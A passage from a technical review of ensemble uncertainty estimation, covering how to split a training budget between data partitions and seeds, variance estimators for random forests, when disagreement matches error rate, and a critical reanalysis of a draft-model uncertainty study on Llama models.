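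The plain method takes the variance of the inner averages, which is V_between. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off* (2022) splits the squared error of this method into a variance term that shrinks with more outer draws (here, partitions) and a bias term that depends only on the number of inner draws (repeats per partition). For ensembles the bias is B/M, and adding partitions does not reduce it. The numbers of partitions and repeats must therefore both grow with the budget, as *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) also notes for the plain method. Under the normal model with A = B, the best M is roughly the cube root of K, or about 10 runs per partition with a budget of 1,000 and 100 with a budget of a million.

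In *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, Sun, Apley and Staum (2011) prove that if the estimator subtracts the leftover inner noise, the best inner sample size stays bounded however large the budget becomes. Their ANOVA-like estimator is V_between − V_within/M when every scenario has the same number of runs, M, and they prove that it is unbiased under mild conditions. They call the method "one-and-a-half-level simulation" and say that the best inner size is often quite small.

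The two-level model gives a simple version of their result. For a large number of runs, the variance of the estimate of A is approximately

(2/K) × (M × A² + 2AB + B²/(M − 1))

and this is smallest when

M = 1 + B/A

The best layout has two runs per partition if A and B are equal, and eleven if B is ten times A. These numbers don't depend on the budget, which only determines how many partitions there are.

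Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, gives the estimator of Sun and colleagues for scenarios with unequal numbers of runs, which is useful when a training run crashes. He also gives a simpler method for two runs per scenario. The first run from every partition goes in one column and the second in another, and the covariance between the columns estimates A. This estimate is unbiased because only the data can make two runs with independent seeds vary together. In three toy problems with 1,000 repetitions each, the typical error fell as one over the square root of the budget.

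A bounded number of repeats per partition is not enough for every disagreement score. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that when the outer calculation is a non-linear function of the inner average, both the inner and outer sample sizes must in general grow without limit for the estimate to converge. Variance is an exception because subtracting V_within/M removes the bias exactly. Entropy has no such exact correction, so with M fixed, the between-partition part of the Jensen-Shannon score keeps some training-run variance however many partitions the team adds.

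### Random forests grown on subsamples

Statisticians have worked on a closely related problem for random forests, where training another member costs almost nothing. Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, considered forests whose trees each train on k examples drawn without replacement from a dataset of n. The variance of the forest's average prediction with T trees is approximately

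(k²/n) × ζ₁ + ζ_k/T

Here ζ_k is the variance of a single tree's prediction, and ζ₁ is the covariance between the predictions of two trees that have exactly one training example in common. If we average the predictions of all trees trained on a given example, ζ₁ is also the variance of that average across choices of the example.

Their procedure for estimating ζ₁ has the same two loops as a nested simulation:

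1. Pick one training example.
2. Draw many subsamples that include it, grow a tree on each, and average the trees' predictions.
3. Repeat this for other examples and take the variance of the averages.

Mentch and Hooker prove that the forest's prediction becomes normally distributed around its expected value as the training set size n grows, if the subsample size k grows more slowly than √n. This holds whether the number of trees grows faster than n, more slowly, or at the same rate. They do not derive the best balance between the number of fixed examples and the number of trees grown for each. In their simulations, a fairly small number of fixed examples was enough in most cases, but they usually grew at least 500 trees for each.

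The rule M = 1 + B/A explains most of the apparent conflict with the advice from nested simulation. One example among k has very little influence on a tree. By a standard inequality for such averages, ζ₁ is at most ζ_k/k. With subsamples of 100 examples, the inner variance is therefore at least 99 times the outer variance, and the rule gives at least 100 trees per fixed example. Changing a whole partition moves a prediction much more than changing one example, so neural ensembles need far fewer repeats. The forest method also did not correct for leftover inner noise, which further increases the number of inner runs it needs.

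Zhou, Mentch and Hooker (2019), in *V-statistics and Variance Estimation*, found that this missing correction matters. They grew forests on 500 examples with subsamples of 100 and compared the estimated variance with the true variance, obtained by generating new data and retraining 100 times. The nested method badly overestimated the variance when both loops had few iterations, and they say it is unclear which combination works best for a given budget. An ANOVA correction similar to that of Sun and colleagues gave fairly accurate results with only 100 trees when subsamples were drawn with replacement, but it subtracted too much when they were drawn without replacement.

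In *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013) prefer the infinitesimal jackknife, which doesn't require choosing two loop sizes. It uses an ordinary forest grown on bootstrap samples. For each training example, it calculates the covariance between a tree's prediction and the number of times the example appears in that tree's sample. The sum of the squared covariances estimates the data variance of the forest's average. Every tree contributes to the covariance for every example. With n training examples and T trees, the estimate is too high by about n/T times the variance between trees. Removing this bias by adding trees alone takes a number of trees proportional to n^1.5, whereas subtracting the bias reduces that to a number proportional to n.

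*The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) extends this type of estimate to general ensembles, but the estimate needs too many members to be practical for large networks. With nine networks trained on bootstrap samples of 9,000 examples, the bias would be about 1,000 times the variance between the networks. Even with the bias subtracted, the noise would still be about 15 times that variance, according to the formula of Wager and colleagues.

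The "bootstrap of little bags", which Wager and colleagues attribute to Sexton and Laake, is closer to an S × M ensemble. It grows a small forest of around ten trees on each bootstrap sample, compares the forests' averages and subtracts the leftover noise. Small ensembles can produce negative variances here too. According to Zhou and colleagues, one software package handles this with a prior that allows only non-negative values.

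Nesting the two loops multiplies the number of neural networks to train. Huang and colleagues point out that bootstrapping a deep ensemble with 50 resampled datasets and five networks per dataset would take 250 training runs. A team limited to ten runs has to decide in advance how best to divide them between the two loops, which requires a rough idea of A and B.

### Choosing the layout with a pilot

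A small model can supply that rough idea. Goda remarks that the method of Sun and colleagues may need a preliminary step of this kind to choose the inner sample sizes. *Technical Note—Bootstrap-based Budget Allocation for Nested Simulation* makes such a step systematic: it resamples an initial set of simulations to choose the outer and inner sizes, then builds confidence intervals that are valid for large samples. A version for ensembles could go as follows:

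1. Decide whether the target is A + B or A alone, and whether it is for single inputs or for an average over a test set.
2. Train a small model on several partitions with several seeds each, using the same number of examples per partition as in the planned experiment. Repeat this with new random splits if the budget allows.
3. Average V_between and V_within over many inputs and use them to estimate A and B. Keep any negative estimates of A in the average, since replacing them with zero would make it too high.
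4. Put A and B into the error formulas for each affordable layout and choose the one with the smallest error.
5. Train the large model in that layout and report the estimate with an interval.

Suppose a team has 9,000 examples and can train its large model only ten times. It first trains a small model in a 5 × 4 layout, with 1,800 examples per partition, and finds an average V_within of 0.010 and an average V_between of 0.0525. Subtracting 0.010/4 from V_between leaves a data variance of 0.050 at the partition size, or 0.010 for the full dataset. A and B are therefore equal, and 5 × 2 is the best layout for scoring single inputs. If V_between were only 0.0125, A would be a fifth of B. The expected errors would be 43% for 1 × 10 and 51% for 5 × 2, so training all ten networks on the full data would be better.

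The ratio may differ in the large model, because width, pretraining and training time can all change B. In a 5 × 2 layout, a wrong ratio makes the choice less efficient but does not bias the estimate, which uses only the new runs. A 1 × 10 ensemble misses the data variance, and if the team corrects for this by multiplying its score by the pilot's (A + B)/B, any error in the ratio biases the result.

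For the interval, Satterthwaite's approximation treats the sum of two variance estimates as a single one with ν degrees of freedom. If X is V_between/S and Y is (1 − 1/K) × V_within, then

ν = (X + Y)² / (X²/(S − 1) + Y²/(K − S))

Suppose the large model gives a V_between of 0.048 and a V_within of 0.012 for one input. Then X is 0.0096, Y is 0.0108, and the estimate of A + B is 0.0204, with about nine degrees of freedom (ν). To get a 95% interval, multiply the estimate by ν and divide by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-square distribution, which are 19.0 and 2.7. The interval is 0.010 to 0.068, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.26 for the prediction on this input.

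## Experiments that compare shared and separate training data

According to the two-level model, members trained on different data should disagree more, because their disagreement then includes data variance. Few experiments test whether this added disagreement makes the score more useful, and most of those also change something else. In one of the most detailed, Kirscher and colleagues trained networks to outline organs and other structures in medical images.

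### Five folds against five seeds

The study used three collections in which several experts had outlined the same images: 19 MRI scans of the pelvis, 89 CT scans of the abdomen and 749 photographs of the retina. On each collection, the researchers trained two ensembles of five networks. The networks in one ensemble came from five-fold cross-validation, so each trained on 80% of the training images. In the other, each network trained on all the training images with a different random seed. Both ensembles used the same architecture and training schedule. The researchers kept the final version of each network, so the images held out in cross-validation could not influence which version they used.

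They measured calibration error as the gap between the ensemble's confidence at each point of an image and the share of expert labels that matched its answer. To test failure detection, they ranked whole images by how much the members' outlines differed. A hospital could use this ranking to accept only the images with the least disagreement and send the rest to a doctor. They calculated the average error among accepted images, then averaged it over every possible share of images accepted. Finally, they correlated each ensemble's uncertainty map with a map of where the experts disagreed. All values are multiplied by 100, and brackets give 95% intervals.

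| Measure | Members | Pelvis | Abdomen | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Cross-validation | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| | Full data | 16.7 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Error among accepted images (lower is better) | Cross-validation | 9.7 (8.9–13.8) | 4.6 (3.9–5.4) | 5.7 (5.2–6.2) |
| | Full data | 9.3 (8.7–13.9) | 4.4 (3.8–5.2) | 5.5 (5.1–5.9) |
| Correlation with expert disagreement (higher is better) | Cross-validation | 54.4 | 50.3 | 73.7 |
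| | Full data | 54.5 | 49.2 | 72.9 |

Calibration improved by a statistically significant amount on all three collections, but this isn't evidence about disagreement. The researchers calculated confidence from the averaged prediction, which doesn't measure how far the members differ. The uncertainty maps show the entropy of the averaged prediction, so they represent total uncertainty. Of the measures in the table, only failure detection uses the disagreement score directly.

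The full-data ensembles did slightly better at failure detection in all three comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. Part of the gain may come from more accurate outlines. On the pelvis scans, the full-data ensemble's average error was about 4% lower both over all images and among accepted images, as would happen if its outlines were more accurate but its ranking was only equally good. The intervals also leave out the variation from training another five networks.

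Cross-validation ensembles matched the experts' disagreement better on the abdomen and retina images. The correlation was higher by 0.011 and 0.008 respectively, which are small but significant differences. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that variation between folds can mimic the ambiguity that makes experts disagree. They recommend training ensemble members on cross-validation folds to model this ambiguity, and on the full data for calibration and failure detection.

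The ensembles were also tested on images from another hospital or another group of patients. Ensembles with full-data members were still better calibrated on all three collections, but the difference was clearly above zero only for the abdomen. On the retina images, the cross-validation ensemble's failure-detection error was 4.3 points lower, with an interval from 11.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher. Neither type of ensemble was consistently better.

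### How much the folds overlap

The comparison changes two things at once, because cross-validation members train on different data from one another and also on less data than members of the full-data ensemble. A third ensemble, with five seeds trained on one fixed 80% of the images, could separate the two effects. Comparing it with the full-data ensemble would show the effect of the amount of data, and comparing it with the cross-validation ensemble would show the effect of varying the data.

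Cross-validation also varies the data much less than disjoint partitions do. Any two members share three of the five folds, or three quarters of their data. The effect is easy to calculate if a prediction is simply an average of the training examples. Let A again be the data variance with the full dataset. A member with 80% of the data has a variance of A/0.8, or 1.25A. The covariance between two members is 0.6A/0.8², or about 0.94A, which leaves only 0.31A to make them differ. If the training-run variance B doesn't depend on the amount of data, the expected corrected variances are:

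| Five members trained on | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|
| The full data | B |
| Four of five folds each | 0.31A + B |
| Five disjoint partitions | 5A + B |

Jain and Bates measured ratios of data part to seed part from 0.07 to 0.62. At those ratios, cross-validation would raise the disagreement score by only 2% to 19%. This is a rough guide because neural networks are not simple averages, but it suggests that differences in failure detection should be small. Little can be inferred from these results about disjoint partitions, where the data part is sixteen times larger.

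Overlapping folds cause another problem when there is no separate test set. In five-fold cross-validation, four of the five members have trained on any given labelled image, so their agreement on it partly reflects memorization. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* avoids this by training three networks with different seeds on one fixed split. None of them had seen the 271 held-out scans, so those scans could be used to test whether disagreement coincided with errors.

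### Using disagreement to estimate the error rate

Research on whether disagreement can reveal a model's error rate without labeled data offers a cleaner comparison of shared and separate training data. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs. They never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of inputs if they are never wrong on the same one. Their disagreement rate can therefore fall anywhere from 0% to 20%, and this arithmetic gives no reason to expect 10% over any other value in that range.

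In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers on random disjoint parts of a dataset until each classifier fitted all its training examples. The rate at which the two classifiers disagreed was usually close to their error rate. This pattern held for image networks, for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 small tasks. It also held for classifiers that made many errors.

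Jiang and colleagues then found nearly the same result for networks trained on one dataset with different seeds, and called it the generalization disagreement equality. The next table lists their CIFAR-10 disagreement rates from an earlier section alongside error rates. The amount of data per network is the same in each row.

| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Difference | Calibration error |
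|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | +0.012 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | +0.013 | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | −0.030 | 0.098 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 | −0.033 | 0.101 |

Disagreement between networks trained on separate data gave the better estimate, slightly above the true error rate. With shared data, disagreement was about a tenth too low. Across the study's other networks and datasets, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate with separate data, and 1 to 1.3 times with shared data.

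Shared data can still be the better choice for a team with a fixed dataset. If the team trains two networks on separate halves, their disagreement roughly estimates the error rate of a network trained on half the data, which is probably higher than that of a network trained on all of it. Training both networks on the full dataset gives an estimate for a network that uses all the data, but this estimate is probably too low.

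### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues proved that the average disagreement and error rates are equal if the ensemble is calibrated. Here the "ensemble" means every network that the training procedure could produce, and each network casts one vote. For the lesion classifier of the earlier sections, the proof has four steps:

1. Group the photographs by q, the share of all possible training runs that would label them cancerous. Take the group where q is 0.8.
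2. Pick two runs at random. The first votes for cancer and the second for harmless with probability 0.8 × 0.2, and the reverse has the same probability. The disagreement rate is therefore 0.32.
3. Calibration means that 80% of the photographs in this group really show cancer. A random run is wrong on these with probability 0.2, and on the other 20% with probability 0.8. The error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is again 0.32.
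4. Both rates equal 2q(1 − q) in every other group as well, so they are equal over all photographs.

Within each group, the correct labels have the same distribution as the votes, so a vote matches another vote as often, on average, as it matches the correct label. The proof works for any source of variation between runs. With shared data, q describes runs on that one dataset, and with separate data it describes runs on new datasets. The calibration condition must therefore hold for the population of runs that each design uses.

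With more than two possible answers, the two rates are equal if calibration holds on average over the answers. Otherwise, they differ by at most the calibration error in the last column of the table. The actual differences are only about a quarter to a third as large as this limit. But the limit ranks the shared and separate data setups correctly, since both calibration and the estimate were worse with shared data.

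The equality applies to the average error of a single network, which is usually higher than the error of the whole ensemble. In the example, a single run is wrong on 32% of the photographs, while a majority vote of many runs is wrong on only 20%. Using disagreement to estimate the error rate of the majority vote would therefore give too high a figure.

Two networks are enough for an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate, but far too few to check the calibration condition. Jiang and colleagues measured calibration with 100 networks. The apparent calibration error rose to between 0.21 and 0.28 with five networks, and to between 0.42 and 0.46 with two. With five networks, the share of votes for a class can change only in steps of 20%, so it is a crude estimate of q even when the underlying population is well calibrated.

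### The calibration condition

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking calibration on new inputs requires their correct answers, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration carries over from data with known answers. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the criticism.

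Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a, collection that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both, calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the second collection, so the guarantee is weakest for the inputs where people most need an estimate.

The equality between error and disagreement held up better than the guarantee. As Kirsch and Gal included more disputed inputs, the difference between the two rates levelled off, and the rates were almost linearly related. They conclude that the regularity is real but that the calibration measures don't explain it. Evidence on unfamiliar data is mixed. Nakkiran and Bansal report that their version of the equality holds less well on such data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture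 (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that such a disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, because the error rate it matches includes errors due to chance. For example, Nakkiran and Bansal labelled 30% of the cats in a training set "object" instead of "animal" and trained a network to fit every label. The network then called roughly 30% of new cats objects. If two such networks did this independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of cats because of the random labels alone. A good match with the error rate therefore doesn't show that the score isolates epistemic uncertainty.

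*Bound to Disagree* (2026) avoids assuming calibration by using a second model whose error rate has a proven upper limit. The first model's error rate can't exceed the second's plus the rate at which the two disagree, so measuring disagreement on unlabelled inputs gives an upper limit for the first model as well. The method works with any architecture or training procedure, but the result depends on how tight the second model's limit is, and a suitable second model can be hard to find when the first is very complex.

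### Tests on language models

Fine-tuned language models start from the same pretrained weights, which could make their mistakes more alike. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on the same data. They did not test whether the error rate equals the disagreement rate, but they published accuracy and agreement for each task, and subtracting these from 100% gives the two rates. The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

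| Task | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 15.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Comparing two uses of a word (WiC) | 31.6 | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| Checking answers about a text (MultiRC) | 21.0 | 23.8 | 12.2 |
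| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 26.8 | 32.4 | 12.8 |

On the first four tasks, disagreement was only 35% to 66% of the error rate. On BoolQ, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about five times out of six. Disagreement was closer to the error rate on the last two tasks, but this is probably misleading. Accuracy varied so much between seeds that some runs may have failed to learn the task, and a failed run disagrees with the good ones on many inputs. The equality that held for image networks trained from scratch is therefore a poor guide to this model.

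Separate data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a less direct method of estimating accuracy on unfamiliar data. Across many models, one compares agreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and fits a line. If accuracy follows the same line, known accuracy on familiar inputs reveals the unknown accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The study varied one thing at a time between fine-tuned models: the random starting weights of the output layer, the order of the data, or the data itself. In the last case, each model trained on its own random 10% of the examples, so any two models had little data in common. The average errors of the resulting accuracy estimates, in per cent of the true value, were:

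| What differed between the models | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

On three of the four tests, training on separate samples was no better than reordering the same data, and on the fourth it was only marginally better. The models agreed too much on unfamiliar inputs, and varying only the output layer's starting weights reduced this agreement the most. The study used small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, and fine-tuned them only lightly. The choice of what to vary may matter less with longer training, as it did for networks trained from scratch.

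The same study also used the agreement rate directly as an accuracy estimate, in ensembles that combined several pretrained models. The estimate was off by 23% to 27% on four sets of unfamiliar reading questions, but by less than 3% on two sentence-classification tests. So even a mixed ensemble can give good estimates on one type of task and bad ones on another.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration condition on single language models by having each one answer the same question repeatedly. The proof also covers this case, with random answers in place of training runs. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, base models (those with only pretraining) were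 nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Their repeated answers agreed more often than they were correct, so disagreement would underestimate the error rate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1%, and the chat format people normally use with these models made calibration slightly worse.

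Reasoning step by step can cause the opposite problem, making disagreement higher than the error rate. On school mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a small lead over the other answers. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to each question are correct and the wrong answers all differ. A single answer is wrong 30% of the time, but two answers disagree about 51% of the time, since they match only when both are correct.

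These two studies measured the calibration of the most probable answer, which is related to the condition in the proof but not identical. They also compared answers from one model instead of several trained models. An ensemble of instruction-tuned models could be better calibrated than each of its members, but neither study tested this.

### Why a correct average can hide wrong scores

Even if average disagreement matched the error rate exactly, the score would not be right for each input. In the group of photographs where q is 0.8, every photograph has a disagreement rate of 0.32, but the chance that a randomly chosen run is wrong is 0.2 for photographs that show cancer and 0.8 for the others. Calibration only ensures that these chances average 0.32 across the group.

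Nakkiran and Bansal tested real classifiers and found that disagreement and error often differ on single inputs. Many inputs have more disagreement than error, others have more error than disagreement, and the differences largely cancel in the average. This rules out a simple explanation of the equality, in which all runs are right on easy inputs and guess at random on hard ones, because disagreement and error would then match on every input.

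This cancellation can hide errors. Suppose an ensemble classifies 1,000 lesions. All runs agree on 800 of them but are wrong about 24 of those. On each of the other 200, 70% of runs are right and 30% are wrong. On average, a random run makes 24 + 60 = 84 errors. Two random runs disagree on an average of 42% of the 200 split cases, which is also 84. The error and disagreement rates are both 8.4%, but a doctor who checks only the cases where runs disagree would miss all 24 unanimous mistakes.

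The equality can hold even when the score cannot identify errors. Suppose half the lesions are cancerous and every training run guesses at random. Two runs then disagree on half the lesions, and each run is wrong on half, as the equality requires. But every lesion has the same disagreement rate, so the score's AUROC is 0.5.

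## The language-model experiment that varied the number of partitions

In February 2026, Park and colleagues published the most direct test on language models of how the number of partitions affects uncertainty estimates. They wanted to estimate a large model's epistemic uncertainty without running several versions of it on every question, which takes a lot of compute. So they trained an ensemble of small models to imitate the large one and used the small models' predictions instead. They call the small models drafts and the large one the target. These terms come from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model draft the next few tokens and a large model accept or reject them.

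### How the estimate works

In the main experiment, the target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, and the drafts were versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion. In two further experiments, drafts with 1 billion parameters imitated the 8B model and the 3B model. All questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The procedure was roughly as follows:

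1. Make three noisy copies of the target by adding random noise to its weights. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the copies at each token is the reference value that the drafts should reproduce.
2. Have the target write four answers to each training question.
3. Train the drafts on these answers for one pass, moving their token probabilities towards the target's.
4. Train one more model of the target's size to give the average prediction of the noisy copies, so that nobody has to run all the copies on every new question.
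5. For each token of a new answer, calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the drafts. Add the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the drafts' average prediction and the prediction of the model from step 4.
6. Compare this sum with the reference value, using RMSE and Spearman correlation.

The stand-in model from step 4 probably causes little of the error. In a separate test with the 8B target, estimates that used it had an RMSE of 0.028 with three noise samples and 0.014 with ten. The drafts' errors were 0.20 or more.

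### Why the score is an average distance

Write p_θ for the prediction of one noisy copy and p_T for the average over the copies. As with any ensemble, the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the mean divergence of the members from their average:

reference = average of KL(p_θ ‖ p_T)

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over tokens y of p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]. The method replaces the noisy copies with K drafts, whose predictions are q_1 to q_K:

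estimate = (1/K) × Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ p_T)

Let q̄ be the drafts' average prediction. For every token y,

ln[q_k(y)/p_T(y)] = ln[q_k(y)/q̄(y)] + ln[q̄(y)/p_T(y)]

Now multiply both sides by q_k(y), sum over tokens and average over drafts. The term with q_k/q̄ becomes the mean divergence of the drafts from their own average, which is their Jensen-Shannon divergence. The logarithm of q̄/p_T is the same for every draft, so averaging over drafts turns the q_k(y) in front of it into q̄(y). The result is

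estimate = JSD(q_1, …, q_K) + KL(q̄ ‖ p_T)

Park and colleagues call the divergence between drafts a variance and the distance of their average from the target's a bias. The identity is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate equals the target's uncertainty. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The table gives each model's probability for "yes", with the divergences in nats:

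| Models | Predictions | Divergence between them | Distance of their average from 0.6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of the target | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Drafts that disagree | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| Identical drafts | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The drafts that disagree reproduce the spread of the noisy copies almost exactly, but their score is nearly three times too high because their average is off by 0.1. The identical drafts get the right score without disagreeing at all. A low RMSE in this experiment therefore means that the drafts are roughly the right distance from the target's average prediction, and it is weak evidence that their disagreement measures anything.

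The estimate also responds to ensemble size differently from an ordinary disagreement score. It averages one distance per draft, so its expected value is the same for three drafts as for nine from the same training procedure. Adding drafts raises the divergence between them on average, but it lowers the distance of their average from the target by the same amount. Only the noise shrinks. For S partitions with three drafts each, the squared RMSE should be about

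b² + c/S

where b is the systematic error, which no number of partitions removes, and c reflects how much the distances vary between partitions and between drafts.

### Results for one, two and three partitions

Park and colleagues trained nine drafts for each pair of models, three on each of three partitions. They calculated the RMSE using the drafts from one, two or all three partitions. For comparison, they added noise to the weights of a single trained draft three, six or nine times.

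| Ensemble | 8B target, 3B drafts | 8B target, 1B drafts | 3B target, 1B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 3 | 0.2050 | 0.4388 | 0.4022 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.2036 | 0.4437 | 0.4023 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.2024 | 0.4478 | 0.3974 |
| One draft, 3 noise samples | 0.2122 | 0.4771 | 0.4238 |
| One draft, 6 noise samples | 0.2145 | 0.4696 | 0.4227 |
| One draft, 9 noise samples | 0.2129 | 0.4674 | 0.4205 |

Going from one partition to three lowered the RMSE by 1.3% with 3B drafts and by 1.2% with the 3B target, where the whole reduction came with the third partition. When 1B drafts imitated the 8B target, the RMSE rose by 2% and the single partition was best, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that partitioning consistently reduces the error. The researchers mention five repeated trials, but the tables give one number per layout and no spread between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

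The formula b² + c/S fits the 3B drafts reasonably well. Fitting it to the results with one and three partitions gives a systematic error b of 0.201. It then predicts an RMSE of 0.203 for two partitions, close to the measured 0.204. Three data points are very few for a fit, but if it holds, an unlimited number of partitions would reduce the RMSE only from 0.205 with one partition to 0.201.

In the middle column, the RMSE rises from 0.4388 for 1 × 3 to 0.4478 for 3 × 3. If the score is the two-term sum and all drafts count equally, the 3 × 3 estimate is the average of three one-partition estimates. The RMSE of an average can't exceed the average RMSE of its parts, so the three one-partition ensembles must have an average RMSE of at least 0.4478. Since the published one has 0.4388, the other two must average at least 0.4523. The choice of partition therefore changed the RMSE by at least 0.0135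 in this pair of models, five times the total improvement in the 3B column. The partition reported as 1 × 3 was probably a good one by chance, in which case the increase doesn't show that more partitions do harm.

Even with error bars, the table could not show whether the number of partitions or the number of drafts matters more. Every trained ensemble has three drafts per partition, so the two numbers grow together. The experiment did not include an ensemble with nine drafts on one partition or one draft on each of nine partitions, either of which would have allowed a comparison with the total number of drafts held fixed.

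The noise-sample rows don't fill this gap. According to the paper's appendix, they use one trained draft and add noise only when making predictions, although the appendix also describes them at one point as larger ensembles trained on a single pooled dataset. Comparing 3 × 3 with nine noise samples therefore changes both the number of partitions, from three to one, and the number of trained drafts, from nine to one. The rows do suggest that one draft is nearly enough. With the 8B target and 3B drafts, one draft with three noise samples had an RMSE only 5% higher than nine drafts from three partitions.

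The extra drafts also take more computation. The researchers measure the computation for one pass through a model by its number of parameters. Three 3B drafts and one pass through an 8B model total 17 billion. With six drafts the total is 26 billion, and with nine it is 35 billion. The baseline, which runs the 8B target three times, totals 24 billion. The researchers chose 2 × 3 as the best compromise, but 1 × 3 requires a third less computation and has practically the same error.

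### Whether separate data caused the improvement

Although the number of partitions hardly mattered, the partitioned drafts did much better than the alternatives in the paper's main comparison. Park and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of their training data. They compared three ways of training drafts. In one, all drafts train on the full data, but each starts from weights with different random noise added. In another, the drafts have noisy starting weights and separate data. The method they recommend uses separate data without the noise. The table gives the RMSE of each, using the 2 × 3 layout for the trained drafts:

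| Training data | Noise in starting weights | 8B target, 3B drafts | 8B target, 1B drafts | 3B target, 1B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained drafts) | – | 0.3266 | 0.5719 | 0.4696 |
| Shared | Yes | 0.3166 | 0.5927 | 0.5875 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.3140 | 0.5638 | 0.5604 |
| Separate | No | 0.2036 | 0.4437 | 0.4023 |

Separating the data while keeping the noisy starts reduced the RMSE of the 3B drafts by only 0.0026. Removing the noise as well reduced it by another 0.1104. Partitioning therefore accounts for about 2% of the total improvement over drafts with shared data and noisy starts. It accounts for more of the improvement in the 1B drafts (19% with the 8B target and 15% with the 3B target), but most of that improvement still came from removing the noise.

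The comparison has no drafts that share their data and start without noise, but the 1 × 3 ensemble comes close. Its three drafts train on the same partition and have no added noise. Its RMSE was 0.2050 with the 3B drafts. With the 1B drafts, it was 0.4388 for the 8B target and 0.4022 for the 3B target. Each RMSE differs from that of the recommended 2 × 3 ensemble by less than 0.005, and with the 1B drafts 1 × 3 is slightly better for both targets. Nearly all the improvement therefore occurred even when the drafts trained on the same data.

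Another table in the appendix provides even stronger evidence. It compares the methods in a setting labelled "6", and its values for the recommended method equal those for one draft with six noise samples in all three pairs of models. The setting therefore appears to use a single trained draft per method. A single draft can't benefit from differences between partitions. Yet the 3B draft trained on one partition without starting noise had an RMSE of 0.2145, compared with 0.3680 for the draft trained on the full data with starting noise. That gap is larger than the one between the full ensembles. (The appendix also says that the recommended method surpasses the approach with six noise samples, but the two sets of numbers are identical.)

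The noise may have damaged the drafts. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Park and colleagues use as their baseline for finding errors. The method adds low-rank noise to a language model's attention weights and measures how much the predictions change. With a 1B Llama model, the measured uncertainty rose steadily with noise strength up to about 0.2, then sharply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such strong noise moves the weights too far from their trained values for the estimates to be reliable, and they use a strength of 0.1. Park and colleagues used 0.5 for the noisy starting weights. Their training lasted one pass and adjusted only small add-on matrices, so it may not have repaired the damage. The two studies may not apply noise to the same weights, so the threshold of 0.2 is only a rough guide.

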